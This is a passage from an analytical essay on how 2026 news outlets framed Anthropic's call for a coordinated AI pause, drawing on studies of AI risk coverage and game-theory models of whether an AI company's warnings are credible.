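Reuters, a third agency, replaced its headline with a more dramatic one. The first version, which ran on June 5 as Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026), ended with "if risks rise". By the next day, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn was running the new version, *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* (2026), which dropped that condition. The web address for Reuters' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk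 losing control* (2026) still contains the old wording, which shows that Reuters changed the headline on the same page.

The second version of the article was more informative than the first, although people who read only its headline were worse informed. The first version mentioned the stock offering only in its last sentence and said little else about Anthropic's conduct. In the second, Reuters added that Anthropic had weakened a safety pledge in February, that it had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that five other AI companies had not immediately said whether they would join. Reuters also wrote in the first sentence that Anthropic wanted laboratories to "consider" a coordinated and verifiable pause.

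### Six frames and their remedies

The loss-of-control frame leads most naturally to calls for a slowdown. In a BBC interview that Pigman quoted, Clark compared the industry to a car with an accelerator and no brake, and Good Morning America mentioned the brake pedal in its headline. The metaphor is easy to grasp, but it leaves out the hardest part of Anthropic's request, which is that other developers slow down too. Anthropic thought that a developer slowing down alone would achieve little. Because a driver can brake without anyone else's agreement, the metaphor may leave readers wondering why Anthropic doesn't slow down on its own.

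The commercial-motive frame was well established before June. In May 2025, after Amodei warned that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, CNN (2025) described him as positioning himself as a truth-teller and added, "He is also a salesman." CNN wrote that if the head of a soda company announced that soda-making had become good enough to ruin the global economy, people would assume he was lying or out of touch with reality. Fortune (2026) called Amodei's January essay both a prophecy and a "novella-length marketing message." It argued that Anthropic's safety work had made its models more reliable and easier to control, which are qualities businesses pay for.

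In March, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* extended the argument to several companies. Altman, Amodei and Alex Karp, the head of the data-analysis company Palantir, had all been issuing bleak warnings, which Axios thought might put off consumers but appeal to investors. To investors, if AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, perhaps only a few companies can build it safely, and those companies deserve the money. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told Axios that the talk was "part fundraising", along with self-justification, a bid for attention and a little ego.

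Axios acknowledged that the executives "could also simply be honest". Paul Keary, chief executive of the consulting firm Teneo, said that some executives regarded the warnings as genuine concern. Several AI chiefs had also told Axios privately that they feared a public backlash strong enough to drive a movement to ban AI. That fear is hard to reconcile with the idea that frightening people is simply good for business, although a message can help a company raise money now and still cause it political trouble in two years.

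By June, journalists already had a phrase for such warnings. Bloomberg wrote that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which it defined as "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad". According to Fudan University, Altman had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to exaggerating a danger before selling the protection. Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, called Anthropic's June post "a classic of the form" in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, published in the New York Times. He objected that AI companies describe the harm their models will do "while acting helpless to do anything about it".

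These labels do not distinguish between two accusations that call for different responses. The first is that a company calls its product dangerous to advertise it, and the remedy is to discount the talk. The second is that the company wants rules that would hold back its competitors, and the remedy is to oppose the rules. Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, was making the second accusation when he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda". AFP reported only the second, in a single sentence, while Bloomberg's definition covers only the first. The New Republic's headline, *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, is milder because "also" allows that the danger may be real.

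In the race frame, the danger is slowing down, and the remedy is to keep going, or at least not to stop first. AFP wrote that American officials and executives had repeatedly argued that any slowdown might hand China "a decisive strategic edge". Chinese critics of pacing also saw the matter as a contest, but one in which a slowdown would help the United States. In September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the American companies' plan a "Cold War tactic".

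The comparison to arms control assumes the same rivalry, but one that a treaty can limit. Anthropic compared a verified pause to limits on nuclear missiles, partly to admit that the AI version would be harder to police. AFP's report included that admission. TechCentral.ie misstated the comparison in its subheading, writing that Anthropic "likens innovation race to nuclear arms control", when Anthropic had likened the pause to arms control.

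The frame was more useful in September, because Amodei had by then described agreements of increasing difficulty. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an AP article, reported four:

1. Countries could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. They could agree to test models before release.
3. They could set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.
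4. They could limit the overall rate of development, or even pause it.

Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the potential destruction but left each side with its deterrent. The comparison partly answers the race argument, since both countries would keep most of their relative strength under such a limit. It also makes a slowdown look less like the single yes-or-no decision presented in most of the June headlines.

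Stories of conflict within the industry shift attention from the danger to who should decide what to do about it. AP did this in June when it compared OpenAI with Anthropic. Under this framing, the obvious remedy is for an elected government to decide, which was OpenAI's own position. But the framing can make a difference of emphasis look like a quarrel. OpenAI and Anthropic both thought recursive self-improvement needed attention, and neither wanted private companies to handle it alone.

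Reports on feasibility often focus on whether anyone could bring about a slowdown and set aside whether it is desirable. In *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, published in Singapore's Straits Times, Tham (2026) argued that effective guard rails would have to come from the United States and China, which makes the remedy government action instead of a pact among companies. Tham also made Anthropic's claim sound more extreme than it was, which makes the proposal look less realistic. According to Anthropic, Tham wrote, AI had "begun building itself" and people were no longer its main builders. Anthropic's post described something close to this for the company's own code, but made clear that people still chose the problems and that the full loop of AI building AI had not closed.

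Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told AP in September that a coordinated slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested that governments could instead hold companies responsible for the risks they create, or restrict the electricity and water that data centres use. Either measure could slow development without requiring rivals to trust each other.

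### From June to September

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn public attention before Amodei published his September essay. On September 10, Lichtenberg (2026) asked in Fortune's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* why this warning had spread so widely when many earlier ones had not. The resignation also changed how journalists introduced Amodei. In June, Scientific American had written that Anthropic's proposal came "just days after" the company filed for a stock offering. The New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) used the same phrase to link his call to an employee's resignation over safety. The first framing prompts readers to look for a financial motive, while the second makes Amodei appear to be answering a critic inside his own company.

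The change is clearest in two articles from the same agency, AFP. In June, Pigman reported the accusation that Anthropic was trying to slow its rivals, and guessed that Musk would not welcome a pause. In September, the Emirati newspaper Gulf News ran AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. This article reported that Musk now sided with Amodei, used Coxon and the Hugging Face break-in as background, and mentioned neither the accusation nor the stock offering. The proposal was harder to describe as a trick against competitors now that competitors had endorsed it, including Altman, who had earlier called this sort of thing fear-based marketing.

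For two days, news reports in several countries focused on the agreement among AI executives. In Ireland, the headline of *'Dario is right'* (Bates, 2026) quoted Musk. In India, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down* added that Altman and Musk backed a "safety push". In Türkiye, Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) named no company. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), published by the American entertainment-business site TheWrap, described a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories. In March, Axios had called fear of AI largely an American phenomenon. Now the fears of American executives were leading the technology pages in several other countries.

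The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026) also quoted a political opponent, President Trump, who complained that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. The paper placed his complaint above a headline about rivals echoing Amodei, so readers would see it before Amodei's argument.

On September 16 the emphasis shifted again, to disagreement within the industry. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026), in Semafor, described "a growing rift in the industry", although Semafor's June item had involved only Anthropic. The same day, AP published *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). ABC News, the Winnipeg Free Press in Canada and the Bangor Daily News in Maine all posted it under the same headline within about two minutes of one another.

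AP's other article that day, also partly by Huamani, reported "rare agreement". The two headlines describe different groups, which is why they seem to contradict each other. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all endorsed Amodei's general direction, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the only head of a frontier developer in AP's survey who rejected a coordinated slowdown. The other clear opponent was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips. Two Microsoft executives supported parts of the plan with reservations. "Divisions" is a fair description of the technology industry as a whole, but it makes frontier developers sound more evenly split than they were.

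In June, reporters mostly treated profit as a possible reason for Anthropic to issue the warning. In September, Huamani and Chan instead listed "profit motivations" among the obstacles to carrying out a slowdown. They also mentioned that Anthropic and OpenAI both planned stock offerings, and that OpenAI was holding off for the year while it worked on safety. The earlier suspicion persisted in the business press. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that investors were more interested in revenue. Axios added that a belief in existential risk might even help AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

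AP did not scrutinize everyone's motives equally. Huamani reported Huang's view that market forces were enough and new laws unnecessary, but did not mention in that passage that Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down. AFP was more even-handed in June, when it mentioned Musk's financial interest in continuing AI development. Journalists who ask what a company gains by warning about AI could also ask what others gain by reassuring the public.

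Some hostile coverage criticized the people speaking rather than the company. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet, called Amodei possibly "the most annoying CEO in the country" and labelled him an effective altruist, a term for followers of a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. The Daily Wire, also conservative, complained that national outlets had reported Coxon's predictions without mentioning how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. The complaint was fair, because his time there affects how much he could have seen. AFP did report that he had joined Anthropic only that year, after working at OpenAI.

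Coverage in these outlets moved from one company's motives to a brief focus on agreement among rivals, and then towards a division in the industry. The June coverage was never only about motives, however, and much of the change probably came from events such as the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, rather than from a change in journalists' habits.

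## What large samples of news show about AI risk coverage

Large samples of news show roughly how often journalists write about people losing control of AI, but almost nothing about how often journalists suspect an AI company of a commercial motive.

### How often loss of control comes up

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines English-language articles on AI published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise every negative effect of AI that an article reported and sort the summaries into risk categories. An article could count towards several categories. The model found at least one negative effect in 16,312 articles.

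| Category of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
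| Environmental | Carbon emissions, loss of biodiversity | 1.9% |

The existential category is closest to the loss-of-control frame. It made up 7.2% of the articles that contained something negative about AI, but fewer than 3% of all 42,853 articles the researchers downloaded.

These figures are rough, because GPT-4o often disagreed with the two researchers who sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand. Its average score was 0.60 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers therefore kept only the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the summaries the human coders had put there. In some of those, more than a third of the model's choices still differed from the coders'. The researchers judged most of the disagreements defensible and only about 15% of all the summaries plainly misplaced. The order of the categories is probably more reliable than the percentages.

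The same three researchers published a second paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), on six countries. They searched the same news database, GDELT, for the same months with almost the same keywords, so the two samples very likely overlap. Where the papers agree, they should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

The second paper sorts risks into seven categories from a repository at MIT, and GPT-4o matched the human coders much better than in the first paper, with a score of 0.90. About 20% of the American articles and 21% of the Israeli ones reported risks of "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category covers unreliable chatbots as well as runaway AI, so the higher figures don't necessarily show more interest in runaway AI than the first paper found. Loss of human agency is in the same category as over-reliance on AI. Neither paper separately measures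 coverage of the fear that Anthropic described in June 2026, and any estimate of how often journalists wrote about it depends considerably on how the categories were drawn up.

### Differences between countries

The six countries' outlets gave the more common risks different weights. Allaham and colleagues report these shares of articles for four of the seven categories:

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
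|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

The differences in each column are larger than chance would be likely to produce, but the figures do not show what caused them. The researchers suggest that the legacy of apartheid may lead South African journalists to focus on discrimination, but acknowledge that they lack the local expertise to say more. They could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, mainly because of paywalls and dead links, so subscription newspapers are under-represented.

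In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to state each story's moral in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. Keywords such as "risk" and "accountability" marked a moral as cautionary, and those such as "progress" and "growth" marked it as about innovation. North American articles were about 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions.

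Piper and Pearman think North American journalists are mostly more negative in general rather than more worried about AI. They estimated that 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions, but 41% of a comparison group of North American articles on other subjects were also negative. After they adjusted for sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points.

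That last step is weaker than it looks, because Piper and Pearman treat the models' answers as a measure of an article's general tone, while the prompts printed in the paper ask how a story represents AI. A bad portrayal of AI is nearly the same thing as a cautionary moral about AI, so controlling for the portrayal would shrink differences in the moral whatever had caused them. It is also unclear how a model should answer for a comparison article that barely mentions AI. A general negative habit is plausible, but this test does not establish it.

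### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

For the United States, Allaham and colleagues sorted 7,893 articles from 69 outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets on the right reported malicious use in 43.1% of their articles and discrimination or toxicity in 36.1%, compared with 36.2% and 24.9% for outlets on the left. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 25.7% of articles on the right and 36.7% on the left. Right-centre outlets had the highest share in that last category, at 40.2%, so the pattern is more a difference between the right and all the other groups than a steady change from left to right. The right-wing group was small, at about 460 articles.

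Similar labels covered quite different complaints in right-leaning and left-leaning outlets, so a count of "discrimination" articles combines them. In right-leaning outlets, malicious use included governments making AI "woke", and discrimination included chatbots trained to favour the left. In left-leaning outlets, discrimination meant things like mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour.

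The difference that matters most for the 2026 calls is in the system safety category, where left-wing outlets tended to write about unreliable products and right-wing outlets about AI that might wipe out humanity or escape its control. The researchers give examples of this difference but do not count how often it occurred. Their 27-country figures are consistent with it, with existential risk appearing in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. So a lack of prior interest in the danger on the American right probably does not explain why conservative outlets such as the Washington Free Beacon mocked Amodei in September 2026.

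### What the rise in "warning" means

Coverage of AI had become more alarmed well before 2026. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They gathered 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, based in the United States, Britain and India, and extracted the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

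They then looked for frames in a narrower sense than Entman's. In linguistics, a semantic frame is a type of situation that a word calls to mind, together with the roles people and things play in it. A program trained on FrameNet, a dictionary of such situations, searches each sentence for words that evoke a frame and labels the phrases that fill the roles. In one of the sentences, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", "warning" evokes the Warning frame, "artists" fills the role of Speaker, and "against using AI-generated images?" that of Topic.

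After the launch, Warning's share of all frames roughly tripled. The number of articles also grew sixfold, but that alone would not have raised the share, so news sites were using the language of warning more often when they wrote about AI.

The rise does not show that journalists believed the warnings. The program detects forms of the verb "to warn", so it would find the same frame in a sentence reporting that critics had laughed at a warning. The rise also does not show that the warnings came from AI companies, since the speakers could be artists, teachers or politicians. AI was part of the phrase naming the speaker in 18% of cases, but these were probably mostly descriptions such as "AI experts", because the term AI filled a role by itself only seven times. ChatGPT may not have been the only cause of the rise, since the open letter asking for a six-month pause was also published in the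 second period.

Human annotation gave better evidence of a change in outlook. Ryazanov and colleagues sampled 400 sentences containing a danger-related frame, half from each period, and had two annotators judge AI's role in each. The share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% according to one annotator and from 31% to 67.5% according to the other. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud, but sentences about vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled.

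Journalists can report more of AI's dangers and still treat the technology as unstoppable. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester paper by Magalhães and Smit, found this in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but they presented its arrival as certain and only its course as undecided. Readers used to such coverage might find it hard to take seriously a company's offer to slow down.

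People were nevertheless already debating whether to slow AI down or speed it up. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) identifies this question as a central part of one of three main debates about the technology, based on a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviews with 57 AI professionals. The study did not count how often newspapers took each side.

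### Who gets quoted

Researchers who studied news sources worried at first that journalists were too ready to pass on good news from companies. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk.

The best-known figure from the study of UK coverage, 33%, has been described in two ways. The Reuters Institute's announcement of the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, described it as the share of articles based on industry sources. A later Institute article, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, described it as industry's share of all the different sources in the coverage, which fits the study's own summary better.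 In both versions, industry's share was almost twice that of universities.

The one comparable American count, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), found a higher share. In a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The Times tended to call them experts without qualification, while it cast academics and campaigners as sceptics and called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The sample covers only one newspaper over three months, and Barakat works for a public interest firm that is critical of the industry's influence. But the pattern recurs in the June 2026 coverage, which mostly quoted professors to cast doubt on Anthropic.

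More recently, Carma, a company that sells media analysis, examined 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets in 37 countries and territories. Middle East AI News reported in *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* that 57% of the coverage was optimistic, and that chief executives were the most visible commentators on AI and the most consistently positive. Loss of human control had become the leading reason for distrust in the coverage. A fear can be the leading reason for distrust and still be absent from most articles, so this finding is consistent with the 7.2% figure for existential risk.

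In 2025, before its calls for a slowdown, Anthropic received 4% of the coverage of AI companies, compared with 22% for OpenAI, according to Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Someone who first read about Anthropic in June 2026 might have had little to judge it by except that article.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) comes closest to measuring how a source with a stake in the story affects a report. It found that coverage in three leading American dailies was generally cautious in tone, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Part of this effect may come from vendors praising their products, rather than from journalists being less critical of companies that speak unopposed. When a developer warns about its own models, relaying its words would instead make an article more negative, so a study that codes only tone would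 record uncritical copying as negative coverage.

### What a better study would record

None of these counts measures whether a report expresses doubt about its source. If Bloomberg Law and AFP both mention that AI might escape human control, they count the same in a tally of topics, although one opened with Anthropic's stock offering and the other left it out. The articles counted are also old. Even Piper and Pearman, who published in October 2026, used articles that stop two years earlier. Carma has since released an analysis that reaches into the first half of 2026 and found a shift towards national security and competition between countries, according to Communicate Online's *AI is no longer just a tool*. That analysis covers at most the first few weeks after Anthropic's June post.

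General schemes for coding technology news do not fill the gap either. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, offers four categories: conceptualisation, newness, user experience and evaluation. They suit a new product better than a company's statement about its own product. For the 2026 calls, coders would need to record something like this for each article:

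| Item | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Statement | Warning, request for regulation, conditional offer or unilateral commitment, in the headline and in the text separately |
| Conditions | Present, distorted or missing |
| Leading frame | Loss of control, commercial motive, race or another, with the remedy it implies |
| The claim | The article supports it, doubts it or only relays it |
| The speaker | The article treats the company as sincere, insincere or mixed, or does not raise the matter |
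| Commercial interest | Absent, mentioned as a fact or offered as an explanation, and whose interest it is |
| Other voices | Who they are, what they stand to gain, and whether they discuss the danger or the company |
| Origin | The outlet's own reporting or an agency's text, and which version |

The separate rows for the claim and the speaker matter most, because an article can accept the danger but doubt the company's motives, and a single scale from trusting to sceptical can't record both. The row on interests also has to include those of opponents of a slowdown.

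Researchers can use the row on origin to count an agency's article only once, but those who want to know what readers saw should keep the copies and weight them by audience. The version of an article also matters. *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023), which describes software for finding the sources in a text, reports that articles gain an average of two sources with each new version. The earliest readers of a story about a company's warning may therefore see few sources besides the company.

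Software could count names and organisations, but doubt about a company's sincerity is harder to code. When Fortune wrote that the timing of Anthropic's post was "raising some eyebrows", it accused nobody, and two careful coders might disagree about whether the article treated the company as insincere. People would first have to code a few hundred articles, and researchers would then need to publish the software's accuracy for each item. An average could hide poor accuracy on sincerity, which is what the study is meant to measure.

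The sample would also need a comparison group, as Piper and Pearman saw. Reports by the same outlets on Anthropic's product launches that summer would show how often they mentioned the stock offering when the company had only good news.

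## What a warning from an interested company can tell us

People who doubt an AI company's warning usually suspect that the company wants to impress buyers, draw attention away from harm it already causes, or get rules that suit it. The other possibility is that its leaders believe what they say. Each explanation depends on several premises, and critics often treat evidence for one as proof of them all.

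### Four explanations

Sincere belief can explain a warning only if a company's leaders think that the danger is real and that talking about it publicly will help. They also need a reason to keep building what they fear. Amodei's reason, in his November essay, is that a careful company at the front can pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices. When recruits told him they had chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies became much more interested in the practice. Amodei conceded that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz doesn't think the benefit justifies the harm. He thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate and its success encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Amodei could sincerely believe in the strategy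 even if Mowshowitz is right.

The hype explanation holds only if buyers or investors take danger as a sign of power and value the power more than they fear the danger, and if the company issues the warning at least partly for that reason. Heffernan (2026), in *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?*, wrote that Amodei was "talking his book", Wall Street slang for hyping the assets in one's own portfolio. Anthropic had gone public the day before, on November 19, and its shares had quickly risen by more than 34%. The rise suggests that months of warnings had not scared investors off, but it doesn't show that the warnings attracted them, because investors could also see how fast the company's revenue had grown.

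Warnings about extinction can distract from present harms only if attention is scarce, talk of extinction crowds out talk of present harms, and the company has more to lose from scrutiny of the present harms. Allaham and colleagues found little sign of crowding out in news from 2022 to 2024, when societal harms such as job losses came up far more often than existential risk. The balance may have shifted by September 2026, but Amodei's essay that month drew attention to a present harm, the Hugging Face break-in, and mentioned similar incidents at Anthropic.

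A warning can lead to regulatory capture only if it makes governments more willing to regulate, the company can influence the rules, and those rules burden its rivals more than itself. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, combined this explanation with the distraction explanation. He accused AI executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" just before a huge stock offering, and considered the possibility that the people building AI might decide how they are governed a more immediate danger. He also acknowledged that the technology was improving and that some dangerous events had happened.

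| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Warnings that began before the company did, match what leaders say in private and continue when they cost money | Warnings that stop when they hurt sales |
| Product hype | Warnings that cluster around launches and fundraising and dwell on how capable the models are | Embarrassing detail about the company's own failures |
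| Distraction | Vagueness about present harms and resistance to legal liability | Disclosure of recent incidents and support for liability |
| Regulatory capture | Requests for rules with high fixed costs, or for federal rules that cancel stricter state ones | Exemptions for small companies and freedom for states to go further |

Timing is harder to use as evidence than the table suggests. Anthropic published its June post within days of filing for its stock offering, as we would expect under the hype explanation. But a company that releases models every few months and raises money nearly as often can hardly publish anything far from a launch or funding round. To show that warnings cluster around these events, a critic would need to compare the dates of many warnings with the dates of many launches and funding rounds.

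Several explanations can also be true at once. An executive may believe in the danger, notice that talking about it impresses investors, and employ lobbyists who prefer rules the company already meets. The AI researcher David Krueger told a committee of Canada's parliament that the idea that the warnings are a publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He added that executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products, and saw no conflict between the two statements.

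### How far a warning should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much weight a warning deserves, given estimates of how often the company would issue one with and without a real danger. If $D$ stands for a real danger and $W$ for a warning,

$$P(D\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(W\mid D)\,P(D)+P(W\mid \text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and that the company would warn 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Out of 100 such cases, the danger would be real in 20, and the company would warn in 18 of them. It would also warn in 48 of the 80 cases where the danger was not real. Since 18 of the 66 warnings would be correct, a warning should raise the reader's belief from 20% to about 27%.

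Another source might warn in only 10% of the harmless cases, or 8 of the 80. Of its 26 warnings, 18 would be correct, so the reader's belief should rise to about 69%. A reader who thinks the company is equally likely to be either kind of source should use the average false-alarm rate of 35% and end up at about 39%.

Suspicion about a company's motives raises the false-alarm rate in this calculation. At most, it makes the warning uninformative, which returns the reader's estimate to 20%. A profit motive for warning is not evidence that the danger is absent, so the stock offering doesn't justify concluding that AI is safe.

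Sincere people also raise false alarms. An executive who sincerely expects catastrophe from every new model would warn about harmless ones, and might have the same 60% false-alarm rate as a cynical one. Evidence of sincerity is therefore a reason to expect fewer false alarms only if sincere people in that position also tend to judge the danger well.

Sellers usually have good reason to keep quiet about danger, which makes their warnings more credible. This is why people tend to believe statements against interest. Suppose a manufacturer would admit a real hazard only 30% of the time and would warn about a harmless product only 1% of the time, because any warning reduces sales. Although it hides most hazards, a warning from it should raise someone's estimate that the product is dangerous from 20% to about 88%.

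An AI company has reasons both to exaggerate risks and to play them down, and their strength varies with the statement. Anthropic's prediction that AI may soon build its own successors also describes a very powerful product. It is harder to see what OpenAI gains when its chief scientist admits that the company's main method of checking its models is becoming less useful. The admission probably deserves more weight than the prediction, even from a reader who trusts both companies equally.

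Agreement among companies is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their conclusions independently. Frontier developers share investors, former colleagues and ways of thinking about AI, so whatever misled one of them could mislead the others. If three companies each had the 60% false-alarm rate and were independent, their warnings together would raise belief to about 46%. With these shared influences, the increase should be smaller.

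The same arithmetic applies to reassurances. If a chip maker would call AI safe 90% of the time if it were safe, and 80% of the time if it were not, its reassurance should lower belief in the danger only from 20% to about 18%. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the idea that AI warnings are a paid influence campaign, for "less-than-pure" reasons. He accepts that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

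### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when it takes no money or effort to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that such a message can still be informative if the speaker would suffer from misleading the listener. In the paper's example, Sally tells an employer whether she has high or low ability. The employer can believe her if she would hate a job that did not suit her, because she then has no reason to lie. But if she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will always claim that it is high, and the employer learns nothing.

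Most real cases fall between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed speaker whose interests partly match the listener's. In the model, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and talk is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

A simple version shows why. Let the true level of danger, $t$, lie anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The company would like the public to believe that the level is $t+b$, and the public knows the bias $b$. Exact figures fail, because the public would subtract the bias and the company would add more to make up for it. But the company can still credibly say "low" when the danger is below some cutoff $a$ and "high" when it is above. The public will then assume the middle of whichever range it hears, $a/2$ or $(1+a)/2$. At the cutoff, the company has to be indifferent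 between the two words, so the belief it wants, $a+b$, must lie halfway between those midpoints:

$$a+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2}+\frac{1+a}{2}\right),\quad\text{which gives}\quad a=\frac{1}{2}-2b$$

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, so the company says "high" across 70% of the scale. A public that understands this still learns something from what the company says. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero, and the company says "high" whatever it knows.

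On this account, a company might credibly tell the public that its models have become more dangerous, but not how dangerous they are to within a few percentage points. According to Stoller, the Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger estimated a 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Listeners who suspect a moderate bias should treat this as a claim that the risk is high and put little weight on the exact figure.

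The model is less helpful in one respect because it assumes that listeners know which way the speaker is biased, but an AI company may want investors to overestimate how powerful its systems are and customers to overestimate how safe they are.

### "We will slow if others do"

A conditional offer to slow down is cheap talk about intentions. Farrell and Rabin analyse such talk with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who goes after it alone catches nothing. The game's payoffs apply easily to two AI companies. In each cell, the company's payoff comes first and its rival's second.

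| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Company races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A company that expects its rival to slow down will want to slow down too, because it gets 9 by slowing down and 8 by racing. So if the rival believes the company's offer to slow down, the company has an incentive to keep it. But a company that secretly plans to race also wants its rival to slow down, since it then gets 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of company would make the same offer, so the rival can't tell from it which kind it faces. Farrell and Rabin credit this argument to the game theorist Robert Aumann. They accept that the argument is strong but suspect that talking would still help the hunters in their example cooperate.

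If racing ahead of a slower rival were instead worth 10, each company would race whatever the other did, so neither would keep a promise to slow down, even if it believed the other would. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Which game AI companies are in depends on how much they value being ahead compared with how much they fear an accident, and outsiders cannot observe either directly. Reliable verification would help in both games because a company could withdraw as soon as its rival cheated, which would make slowing down less risky and cheating less rewarding.

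Until others agree, the company that made the offer can carry on as before. It might not lose much afterwards either, since Amodei said coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". This makes the plan more practical, but it also makes support for the plan weaker evidence of sincerity. A company can also request legislation with little risk to its business if Congress is unlikely to pass it. In June, The New Republic wrote that many of Amodei's policy ideas sounded nice enough but had little chance while Donald Trump was president.

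Farrell and Rabin also discuss two dominant companies in an ordinary market, one of which tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If both do so, they split a monopoly's profits. A slowdown could similarly spare AI companies some of the cost of competing with each other, so even a sincere offer to slow down deserves attention from antitrust officials.

### Costly signals

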